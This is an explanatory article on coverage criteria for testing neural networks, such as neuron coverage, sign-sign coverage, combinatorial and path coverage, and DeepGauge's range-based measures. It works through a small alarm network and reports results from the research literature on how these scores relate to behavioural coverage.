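# Coverage criteria designed for neural networks and their relation to behavioural coverage

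## Why does code coverage say little about a neural network?

A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a set of tests must exercise and scores how much of it they have exercised. Software engineers have used such criteria for decades to judge a test suite, the set of inputs on which they try out a system. The most familiar criteria count lines or branches of code. A neural network also runs as code, but it learns its rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post from training data. Programmers don't write those rules as lines of code, so counting lines doesn't measure how many of the rules the tests have exercised. Since 2017 researchers have therefore proposed criteria that count a network's neurons, layers, decision paths or learned concepts. Most of these measure structural coverage, which is coverage of a system's internal parts. Researchers disagree about how well such scores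 indicate that the tests have brought out the range of things a network can do.

### What coverage is for

Testers can't run a sizeable program on every possible input, so they need a rule, or criterion, for deciding how much testing is enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) distinguishes two uses of a criterion. As a stopping rule, it determines whether the suite has met a requirement, such as running every statement. As a measurement, it gives a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of statements run so far. In both cases, testers can use the items not yet covered to choose the next test.

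In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart sought a criterion so strong that if a program passed a test suite satisfying it, the program would contain no errors. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion can guarantee this, so they settled for approximations. A full score means that the tests exercised every item the criterion lists, and how much confidence that justifies depends on what those items are.

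Take a three-line program for a fire alarm:

```
alarm = False
if smoke or heat: alarm = True
return alarm
```

Statement coverage asks that every statement run at least once. One test is enough: smoke true, heat false. A faulty version that always sounded the alarm would pass it. Branch coverage asks that each decision go both ways, so it needs a second test in which both readings are false and the alarm stays silent. Those two tests still miss a version whose second line reads only `if smoke`, because heat never changes in them. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, asks for tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Adding a test with smoke false and heat true does this: set beside the all-false test, only heat differs, and the alarm flips. (Even these three tests would pass a program that sounded for smoke or for heat but stayed silent for both together.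 Only the fourth combination catches that.)

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* why aviation accepted MC/DC as a compromise. For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Software from five airborne systems in 1995 contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 inputs, MC/DC might need only 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 69 billion, or some 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

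DO-178B, the guidance developers usually followed to get airborne software approved in the United States, therefore calls for MC/DC at level A, its most demanding software level, and for weaker criteria below that. Testers write tests from the requirements, then check which code those tests reached. Code that the tests don't reach may do something nobody asked for, which is a safety concern on an aircraft. According to the tool vendor LDRA, the successor standard DO-178C keeps MC/DC obligatory at level A, and the FAA, in *AC 20-115D* (2017), tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. NASA lists comparable requirements for cars and spacecraft.

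### The same code for every input

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula as N(X) = σ(Σ wᵢ · Nᵢ(X) + b), where the Nᵢ are the values of the neurons one layer back. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of σ is the neuron's activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer usually has one neuron per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights by adjusting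 them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large set of labelled examples, the training data.

As a program, such a network is about as short as the fire alarm:

```
for W, b in hidden_layers: x = relu(W @ x + b)
scores = W_out @ x + b_out
return argmax(scores)
```

Here `W` holds a layer's weights and `@` stands for the multiplying and adding. Any single photograph runs all three lines, and the loop always runs once per layer. The code has no compound conditions for MC/DC to test. If `relu` explicitly compares each value with zero, one input will normally send some neurons down each branch, which completes branch coverage too.

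Different inputs run the same lines of code but produce different numbers. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1 for the input (1, 0). For (0, 1) the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. If the trained weights are swapped for random ones, the coverage report stays the same, although the network now recognises nothing. In the aviation case, a line that no test reached gave an engineer something to investigate, because they could ask which requirement it served. In a network, the same line serves every class and every input. Code coverage is still useful for the software around the network, such as the routine that resizes an image beforehand, but a full score gives no information about what training put into the weights.

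*DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage, measured the difference between code coverage and neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The researchers ran fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, on ten inputs picked at random from each network's test set. They measured code coverage by counting the lines run in the Python code for training and testing, and set the neuron threshold at 0.75, rescaling a layer's activations to between 0 and 1 where necessary.

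| Task and dataset | Code coverage | Neuron coverage, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering a car (driving video) | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Malicious PDFs (Contagio/VirusTotal) | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Malicious Android apps (Drebin) | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

A later version of *DeepXplore*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that for most of the systems, a single random input achieved full code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage.

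The 100% code coverage scores are the firm result, because a score that almost any test suite reaches cannot distinguish a good suite from a poor one. The neuron coverage scores don't fully support the paper's conclusion that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how comprehensive the tests are. A score below 100% may still not measure anything useful, and how far below it falls depends on the threshold. Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum. The full PDF test set took it to 100%, while all 10,000 MNIST test images left the three digit-recognition networks at 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

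*DeepXplore* does offer some evidence that activations track what a network has learned. In a digit network of 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 on average. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. So different answers involve partly different neurons, at least for digits. But this doesn't show how many responses remain untested once every neuron has been active at some point.

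### Behavioural coverage

A tester would like to know a suite's behavioural coverage, which is the share of the system's distinct responses, over the inputs it may receive, that the tests trigger. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, define behaviour as the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs. Following Weyuker's 1983 proposal, they judge a suite by inferring a model of the program from the tests alone and checking how well the model predicts outputs for other inputs. Their example is a short program that sorts people by body mass index. Five tests cover every branch and every path, but none uses a person with an index between 21 and 25, where a bug makes the program answer "overweight" instead of "normal". They argue that a suite covering 75% of the branches might explore 15% of the behaviour, or just as easily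 5%.

Mature software shows the same gap. In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) had a language model read the documentation and source of 8,922 methods in ten popular Java libraries and list what a user would expect each method to do. The model found 20,729 behaviours, with a precision of 93.1%, and by a conservative estimate the tests failed to check 17.5% of them. Even among methods with perfect line coverage, 38.2% had unchecked behaviours. For example, one method is supposed to return the same empty array every time. Its only test runs all of its code but checks only that the array is empty, so the test would still pass if the method returned a new array on each call.

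For Java, the documentation supplied the list of behaviours. A trained network has no such list, so the hard part is deciding what to measure coverage against. Ten well-chosen images can produce all ten of a digit classifier's possible answers without testing it adequately. The responses that matter are more specific, such as reading a slanted 7 as a 1, and no document lists them. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose defining test adequacy for vehicles and drones against the system's specifications and hazards. They would check whether the tests have exercised the relevant objects and relations in a scene, the known failure modes, and conditions close to the safety limits. They think neither code criteria nor their neural counterparts suffice where the failures that matter are failures of the whole system's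 behaviour. However, their paper is a research agenda, and the list they call for can include only hazards that somebody has thought of.

Accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network gets right, does not measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests cover. A network can reach 99% accuracy on ten thousand nearly identical images while most of its behaviour remains untested. Usman and colleagues observe that good accuracy leaves it unclear whether the tests included the corner cases.

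Coverage is also different from diversity among the inputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a very diverse suite may consist almost entirely of corner cases and omit ordinary inputs. Diversity also depends on how distance is measured, since two images may have similar pixels but produce very different activations. It is not obvious which distance a tester should prefer.

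Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish coverage from finding faults. In a suite of only inputs known to fool the network, every test reveals a fault, but the suite may not exercise the network's normal operation. Similarly, in ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less than a broad suite that triggers none.

### The oracle problem

Counting faults requires knowing the right answers. Testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and for a new input to a neural network, the only oracle is often a person with time to label it. Sometimes a person cannot tell either. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a security professional who has trouble judging whether a file is malicious without executing it. Studies of networks therefore differ in what they count as a fault. Some count single wrong outputs, some count groups of similar wrong outputs, and others count defects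 that the researchers planted themselves.

Researchers can avoid labelling new test inputs by changing a labelled input so little that the right answer must stay the same. If the network gets the changed input wrong, that input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are an easy source of faults, and Kim and colleagues note that most studies of coverage criteria rely on them. They are a narrow sample, though, because a network can also fail on ordinary or borderline inputs that no attack method would generate.

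*DeepXplore* used other networks as the oracle. If several networks trained for the same task disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. The method found a driving network that correctly turned left on one image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. It misses mistakes that all the networks share, and they may well share some if they learned from similar data. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts violations of "decision stability", cases in which the prediction changes when it should not, and does not check whether predictions are correct.

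Planting defects is another way to avoid the question. A mutant is a copy of a program or network with a deliberate defect. A test suite kills the mutant if at least one test makes the copy and the original give different outputs. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `or` to `and` in the fire alarm creates a mutant that the smoke-only test kills. As *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) remarks, nobody needs to know which output is right. For networks, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepMutation, which can make mutants by altering a trained model directly, without further training. These artificial defects may not resemble the ones that training produces.

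### How criteria relate to one another

Monotonicity means that adding tests never lowers the coverage score. Kim and colleagues write this as f(X) ≤ f(Y) when test suite Y contains suite X. Statement coverage is monotonic because a line stays covered once a test has run it. Accuracy is not monotonic, since adding one misclassified image can lower it.

One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. MC/DC subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage. Zhu and colleagues report a proof by Frankl and Weyuker that a subsuming criterion is not always better at detecting faults, although Zhu later showed that it is in certain testing scenarios. A criterion specifies which items the tests must reach but not which inputs must reach them, so a suite built for the weaker criterion may happen to contain an input that exposes a bug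 missed by a suite built for the stronger one.

Some coverage criteria for neural networks adapt software metrics, while others start from properties of trained networks. Among the adapted criteria, neuron coverage treats a neuron roughly as a statement, and the network versions of MC/DC treat neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Surprise adequacy is a network-specific criterion. It measures how far an input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen layer or set of neurons, lies from the traces of the training data. Some criteria fall between the two types. K-multisection neuron coverage, for example, checks items off a finite list, as software metrics do, but the items depend on the training data. It divides the range of activations that each neuron showed on that data into k sections and counts how many sections the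 tests reach.

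## What happens when code-coverage metrics are carried over to neurons?

An adapted criterion substitutes parts of a network for the parts of a program that a software metric counts. What such a criterion can miss is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. Take one with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either −1 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = relu(x1)
h2 = relu(x2)
alarm = (h1 + h2 - 1.5 > 0)
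```

Each hidden neuron outputs 1 when its input is 1, and 0 when its input is −1. The network has only four possible inputs, and one of them sets off the alarm.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | silent |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | silent |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | silent |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | alarm |

A tester who tries only (1, −1) and (−1, 1) never sees the alarm. A useful criterion should give this suite a low score.

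### Neuron coverage

In symbols, *DeepXplore*'s neuron coverage for a set of neurons N, a set of tests T and a threshold t is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. To compute it, a tester runs each test through the network, compares every activation with t, and ticks off the neurons that exceed it. The cost is one run per test plus a yes-or-no entry for each neuron, which makes this the cheapest of the adapted criteria.

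At a threshold of 0, the test (1, −1) activates h1 and (−1, 1) activates h2. Neuron coverage of the hidden layer is therefore 100%, so a tester guided by the score has no reason to add (1, 1).

The analogy with statement coverage is closer than it may look. Huang, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a set of slides, writes a single neuron as a piece of code, with u for the weighted sum and v for the activation:

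```
v = 0
if u > 0: v = u
```

A test activates the neuron exactly when it runs the assignment after the `if`. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 is therefore equivalent to statement coverage of a program in which each neuron has its own copy of these lines instead of sharing them. It has the same weakness as statement coverage, since it records which items have run at some point but not which ones ran together.

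*DeepXplore*'s motivating example has this problem. It describes a classifier of cars and faces in which one neuron detects noses and another detects the colour red. A photograph of a clown activates both, and the network misclassifies it as a car. Random tests will rarely include a red nose, so the paper presents the clown as the kind of case that low-coverage testing misses. But an ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons, just as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do in the alarm network, so full neuron coverage doesn't require the clown.

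Counting the output neuron as well would reveal the gap here, since our two tests would then score 2 out of 3. *DeepXplore* divides by all the neurons in the network, while *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers only hidden ones. But whether including the output helps depends on how the network represents its answer. Suppose the network instead had two output neurons, one with the value h1 + h2 for "alarm" and one with a constant 1.5 for "silent", and gave whichever answer scored higher, as most classifiers do. All four answers would stay the same, but (1, −1) would now give the alarm neuron a value of 1, which is above the threshold, and coverage would be back at 100% without an alarm.

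Testers can construct inputs to activate neurons that remain uncovered. *DeepXplore* holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise an inactive neuron's output. Concolic testing, which alternates ordinary runs with a mathematical solver, first looks for the neuron closest to activating. In Huang's example, a neuron with a weighted sum of −1 is chosen before one at −100. The solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the sum positive. On handwritten digits (MNIST), Huang reports neuron coverage of 97% to 98% for this method, compared with 80% to 83% for *DeepXplore*.

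### How the threshold changes the score

Neuron coverage requires choosing a threshold t because activations vary by degree, whereas a line of code either runs or doesn't. Usman and colleagues measured the neuron coverage of standard test sets at four thresholds. They used LeNet networks, which classify handwritten digits; ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs; and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

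| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.6% | 76.1% | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% |

A coverage figure is close to meaningless without its threshold. ResNet20's coverage drops from 99% to 14% between the last two columns, although the network and the tests are the same. The ranking of the networks also changes, with LeNet-1 tying for the highest score at a threshold of 0 but scoring second lowest at 0.75.

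No positive threshold has a special claim to be right, because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In the alarm network, halve the weight going into h1 and double the weight coming out of it:

```
h1 = relu(0.5 * x1)
alarm = (2 * h1 + h2 - 1.5 > 0)
```

All four answers are the same as before, but h1 now never exceeds 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the hidden layer's coverage therefore cannot exceed 50%, whereas the original network reaches 100% with two tests. Rescaling each layer's activations to between 0 and 1, as *DeepXplore* did, doesn't solve this, because whether a neuron counts as covered then depends on how active the other neurons in its layer are. A threshold of 0 avoids the problem, since multiplying by a positive number never changes whether an activation is above zero, but it is also the easiest threshold to satisfy.

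### Saturation

Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) showed in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the paper behind Huang's slides, how easy it is to reach high neuron coverage. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons and at least 97% accuracy. For each network they picked 25 test images at random and gave every black pixel a random value between 0 and 0.1, to activate as many neurons as possible. Neuron coverage was almost 100% for all ten networks, and the test suites contained no adversarial examples. The changed pixels made the images slightly unusual, but nobody had searched for inputs that would activate particular neurons.

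This is unsurprising, because a neuron that activates on one image in five has a probability of 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, of staying inactive through 25 independently chosen images. Only neurons that respond to something rare will keep the coverage score low for long.

Other experiments found even faster saturation. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, two inputs are enough for 100% coverage on LeNet-1 at threshold 0, because most inputs activate nearly all of its neurons. Many wrong answers remain to be found when coverage reaches 100%. (The same paper reports an average of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three LeNet networks, supposedly also at threshold 0. This is hard to reconcile with the two-input result, and it exactly matches the average of the three digit-network scores that *DeepXplore* reported at 0.75, so it probably belongs to that threshold.) Usman and colleagues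 measured 100% coverage at threshold 0 on one of their networks using 800 images of a single digit, so a tester relying on that score could stop before testing the other nine digits.

### Sign-sign coverage

The natural response is to borrow a stronger software metric, such as MC/DC, which requires each condition to change the outcome of a decision on its own. Sun and colleagues treat every neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the previous layer. They reason that deeper neurons represent more complex features built from simpler ones, so tests should exercise both the presence of the simple features and their effect on the complex ones.

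The items to cover are pairs, each made up of a condition neuron in one layer and a decision neuron in the next. A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU passes its weighted sum through unchanged, and negative if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Two tests sign-sign cover a pair if:

- the condition neuron's sign differs between the two tests;
- every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign;
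- the decision neuron's sign differs between the two tests.

The score is the share of pairs that some two tests in the suite cover.

The alarm network has two pairs to cover, each consisting of a hidden neuron and the output. Our original tests cover neither, because going from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) changes both hidden neurons and leaves the output negative. To cover the pair of h1 and the output, the tester needs two inputs that differ only in h1 and give different answers. Only (−1, 1) and (1, 1) meet this condition, so the tester has to add (1, 1), the alarm case missing from the original tests. The inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) cover the pair for h2 in the same way. Three tests therefore give 100% coverage, which matches the n + 1 tests that ordinary MC/DC needs for a decision with two conditions.

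A sign-sign covered pair is evidence of an influence, but weaker evidence than MC/DC gives. In a program, holding a condition fixed means holding a true-or-false value fixed. In sign-sign coverage, the other neurons must keep their signs but may change their values. Suppose inputs could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the alarm depended only on whether h2 exceeded 0.5. The tests (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.8) would then cover the pair of h1 and the output, even though h1 has no effect on the output. The sign of h1 changes, h2 stays positive, and the output flips because h2 rises above 0.5.

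The criterion also exposes the missing answer only because our alarm depends on the sign of one neuron. In the version with two output scores, the alarm score h1 + h2 never falls below zero, so its sign never changes and no test suite could cover either of its pairs.

Finding suitable tests is the hard part. Two ordinary photographs usually differ in the signs of many neurons, so they rarely isolate a single neuron. Usman and colleagues measured sign-sign coverage of only 6% to 44% for the standard test sets of their five networks, even after loosening the criterion to apply to groups of neurons. Some of their suites of 800 digit images scored 0%, whether they contained one digit or all ten.

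Sun and colleagues therefore construct the tests. They start from a correctly classified image and record the sign of each neuron. Once the signs are fixed, each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero, so the early layers become a linear function of the pixels. They can then use linear programming, a fast, standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The solver looks for an image that reverses the signs of the condition neuron and the decision neuron, keeps the other recorded signs, and minimises the largest change to any pixel. If no such image exists, they try another starting image, up to 40 in all.

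On their ten networks this achieved sign-sign coverage of between 86.7% and 100%. The largest network had 388 neurons outside its input layer but 23,602 neuron pairs, and its suite contained 20,459 pairs of tests. Each call to the solver took between half a second and a second, so the successful calls alone would take three to six hours. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the neuron pairs with the ten largest weights into each decision neuron. That cut the suite to 2,806 pairs of tests, which covered a similar share of the remaining neuron pairs. This is a sensible way to reduce the work, although a small weight can still matter if the neuron it connects from produces large activations.

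### The other three MC/DC-style criteria

A neuron's value can change without changing sign, so Sun and colleagues defined three more criteria to accompany sign-sign coverage. For each, the tester sets a rule for how large a change in value must be to count.

Sign-value coverage still requires exactly one condition neuron to change sign, but the decision neuron must keep its sign while its value changes substantially. In the alarm network, changing the input from (−1, −1) to (1, −1) switches on h1 and moves the output from −1.5 to −0.5. If a threefold change counts as substantial, this covers the pair for h1, and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1) covers the pair for h2. The three inputs that don't trigger the alarm are then enough for 100% sign-value coverage.

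Value-sign coverage requires the condition layer to change in value but not in sign, and the decision neuron to change sign. For value-value coverage, no signs change, but the decision neuron's value still changes substantially. (An early version of the paper measures the change across the whole condition layer and uses the names distance-sign and distance-value.) Neither kind of coverage is possible in the alarm network, because a hidden neuron there that keeps its sign also keeps its value. If inputs could vary continuously, (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 1) would provide value-sign coverage. Both hidden neurons are active in both cases, but the sums are 1.4 and 2, and only the second exceeds 1.5.

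Sun and colleagues counted a change as large if the value at least doubled for sign-value coverage or grew at least fivefold for distance-value coverage. They admit these choices are experimental. The distance-based versions need far fewer tests because they don't single out a condition neuron, so one pair of tests per decision neuron is enough. For the 388-neuron network, the suites shrank to around 300 pairs.

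### Combinations within a layer

Neuron coverage does not measure which neurons are active together, a gap that combinatorial testing addresses directly. In ordinary software, most faults involve an interaction between only a few parameters, so testers try every combination of values within each small group of parameters instead of every combination of all of them. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to the neurons of a layer, treating each as either on (above zero) or off.

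For a chosen t, the tester lists all groups of t neurons in a layer. Each group has 2ᵗ possible on-off states. Ma and colleagues define three scores:

- *Dense coverage* is the share of all states, over all groups, that the tests produce.
- *Sparse coverage* is the share of groups for which the tests produce every state.
- *(p, t)-completeness* is the share of groups for which the tests produce at least a fraction p of the states.

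They illustrate the difference with four neurons and four tests, which produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Four of the six pairs of neurons show all four possible states. Neurons 1 and 3 are always equal, and so are neurons 2 and 4, so these two pairs show only two states each. Dense coverage is 83.3%, because 20 of the 24 possible pair states appear. Sparse coverage is about 67%, because four of the six pairs show every state. (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%, because every pair shows at least half its states.

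The alarm network has a single group, h1 and h2. Our two tests produce the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), so two-way dense coverage is 2 of 4 and sparse coverage is 0 of 1. With these scores, unlike with neuron coverage, the tester can see that something is missing. Completing them requires adding both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as tests, which in a network this small means trying every input.

Ma and colleagues tested the idea on two digit-recognition networks, with three and five hidden layers. They sampled 50 images for which 10,000 random alterations, none changing any pixel by more than 0.15, had produced no adversarial example. Random alterations of these images averaged two-way sparse coverage of 2.3% and 1.2% on the two networks. When they used a solver to target the missing states, coverage reached 93.6% on the smaller network after an average of about 8,000 tests per image, and 97.8% on the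 larger one after about 13,400. The guided tests included adversarial examples for all 50 images. It is hard to tell how much the criterion contributed to this result, because the solver also searched for the smallest change that would produce each state.

A tester can usually set a program's parameters directly and combine them freely, but the neurons of a hidden layer can only be controlled through the network's input. Because they all depend on the same input, a given combination may be difficult or impossible to produce. Ma and colleagues themselves regard the solver's ability to handle practical networks as a big concern.

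*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* combines this approach with MC/DC by taking triplets, each with two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and applying two-way coverage within each triplet. Ten random inputs reached 8.9% coverage on average across three LeNet networks. Even 550 guided inputs reached only 31%, and about 11.6% on LeNet-1, where the most common pattern has every neuron active. The alarm network's triplet (h1, h2 and the output) can never be fully covered, because the alarm cannot sound while h1 is off. Trying all four inputs fully covers only one of its three pairs.

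### Paths across layers

Path coverage in software counts the routes that tests take through a program's branches. For a network, a k-step path can be defined as a sequence of neurons, one from each of k + 1 consecutive layers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepPath, which marks each neuron on such a path as active or inactive. A test covers the resulting state path if it produces exactly that sequence of states. DeepPath has versions for activated paths, activated paths tied to the output, and paths in every possible state.

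The alarm network has two one-step paths, from h1 to the output and from h2 to the output. If only fully active paths count, our original tests cover neither, and adding (1, 1) covers both. If every combination of on and off counts, each path has four states, making eight in total. The original tests cover four of them, since each hidden neuron appears both on and off with the output off. Adding (1, 1) raises this to six. The last two require an alarm while h1 or h2 is off, which this network can't produce, so the score can't go above 75%.

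Computing a score from recorded activations is straightforward, but the list of paths grows with the product of the layer sizes. A path also shows only that its neurons were active for the same input, without showing that one affected the next. (Later criteria such as *NPC* (2022) try to follow only the neurons that matter to a decision.)

Here are the scores for the alarm network as the suite grows:

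| Criterion | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | Adding (1, 1) | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, hidden layer, t = 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Two-way dense coverage | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Two-way sparse coverage | 0/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Sign-sign coverage, hidden layer to output | 0/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Fully active one-step paths | 0/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| One-step paths in every state | 4/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
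| Has the alarm sounded? | no | yes | yes |

### Which criteria subsume which

Sun and colleagues drew a diagram in which an arrow between two criteria means "weaker than", so the stronger criterion subsumes the weaker one. Besides the criteria above, the diagram includes k-multisection coverage; boundary coverage, which measures whether activations fall outside the range a neuron showed in training; top-k coverage, which measures whether a neuron has ever been among the k most active in its layer; and safety coverage, which requires a test for every activation pattern, or combination of signs the hidden neurons can take.

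| Weaker criterion | Criteria that subsume it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Sign-sign, value-sign | none |
| Neuron coverage | K-multisection | the neuron's training range is more than just 0 |
| K-multisection | Sign-value, value-value | a suitable rule for value changes |
| Boundary | Sign-value, value-value | a suitable rule for value changes |
| Top-k | Value-sign, value-value | a suitable rule for value changes |
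| Sign-sign | Safety coverage | none |

Full sign-sign coverage guarantees neuron coverage of the decision neurons, because whenever two tests cover a pair, the decision neuron is positive, and so active, for one of them. The reverse does not hold, since two tests activated every hidden neuron in the alarm network without covering a pair. Sun and colleagues describe their four MC/DC-style criteria as incomparable with one another. For instance, full sign-value coverage is possible without any sign-sign coverage, as shown earlier.

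The arrows that depend on "a suitable rule" are weaker than they look. The proof that sign-value coverage subsumes k-multisection coverage relies on a rule chosen so that the decision neuron's value lands in one particular section. Covering all k sections would take k such rules. The doubling rule that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments does not guarantee that the value lands in any given section.

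The arrow from sign-sign to safety coverage also needs a qualification, because it holds when the decision neuron is hidden but not when it is an output neuron. An activation pattern records only the signs of hidden neurons. If the inputs to the alarm network could vary continuously, a tester could use (0.7, 0.7) in place of (1, 1). The four tests would then produce all four hidden patterns and complete two-way coverage without raising an alarm, so sign-sign coverage of the output would be zero.

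The diagram leaves out how sign-sign coverage relates to the combinatorial criteria, but the same suite shows that neither sign-sign coverage nor full two-way coverage guarantees the other. The three tests that complete sign-sign coverage, for example, leave the state (0, 0) untested, so they don't achieve full two-way coverage. Both criteria subsume neuron coverage at threshold 0, provided each layer has at least two neurons.

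These relations apply only when a suite reaches 100% coverage. A suite with 87% sign-sign coverage isn't necessarily better than one with 80%, nor does it necessarily have 87% neuron coverage. Since suites seldom reach 100% on the stronger criteria, the diagram is less useful in practice than the corresponding hierarchy for code.

### The price of a stronger criterion

Each criterion's definition determines how many items are on its list. The table below assumes that every layer has the same number of neurons.

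| Items to cover | 100 neurons per layer | 1,000 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs between two layers | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Two-way states in one layer | 19,800 | about 2 million |
| Three-way states in one layer | about 1.3 million | about 1.3 billion |
| Two-step paths in every state | 8 million | 8 billion |
| On-off patterns of one layer | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |

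A single test can cover many items, so the suites need not be this large. Every test of a 1,000-neuron layer produces one state for each of its 499,500 pairs of neurons. But testers still have to track all the items and search for inputs that cover the missing ones, and large language models have even wider layers. Huang estimates that a whole network has more than 2 to the power of 10,000 activation patterns, and points out that going through them all would amount to formal verification, which proves a property for every input instead of sampling some.

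The other difficulty is that some items are unreachable, which makes low scores hard to interpret. Software has unreachable code too, but a programmer can often see why no input reaches it. In a network, two neurons that learned nearly the same feature may never take different states, and this can't be seen from the list of items to cover. A two-way score of 75% could then mean that the tests are poor, or that they have already produced every combination the network can produce.

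Failed searches don't resolve the question either. Sun and colleagues' solver preserves the signs of all neurons in the earlier layers. Sign-sign coverage doesn't require this, but allowing other combinations would take too much computation. The solver can therefore fail on a pair that some other input would cover. In their largest network, 3,143 pairs remained uncovered, and nobody knows how many of those an input could cover.

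## How is coverage defined from the activations seen in training?

A single activation threshold works poorly when one neuron ranges from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 50. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring each neuron against its own range in training instead. The tester runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. *DeepGauge* calls the interval between those values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. The tester then checks how much of each interval the tests reach, and which neurons have activations outside it.

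### Inside and outside the training range

For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections. With T for the tests and N for the neurons, the score is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ |{sections of n that some x ∈ T reaches}| / (k × |N|)

Two other scores count activations beyond the range. Neuron boundary coverage counts both ends, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper one:

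NBC(T) = (|{neurons pushed above their range}| + |{neurons pushed below it}|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = |{neurons pushed above their range}| / |N|

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, so each section is 2 wide. Four tests with activations of 1, 1.5, 7 and 12 reach the first and fourth sections, so the k-multisection score is 2/5. The activation of 12 lies above all five sections and covers the upper corner. For this neuron alone, boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong activation coverage is 1.

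Using each neuron's own range avoids neuron coverage's rescaling problem, because the sections scale with the neuron's activations and the score stays the same. The sections are also easier to reach than combinations of neurons. In an image network, gradually blending one training image into another takes a neuron through every value between its activations on the two images, so every section has an input that reaches it, though that input may be a meaningless blend.

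But the criterion still treats neurons separately. In the two-neuron alarm network, each hidden neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1. The tests (1, −1) and (−1, 1) put each neuron once in the lower half of its range and once in the upper half. K-multisection coverage with k = 2 is therefore 100%, even though neither test sets off the alarm.

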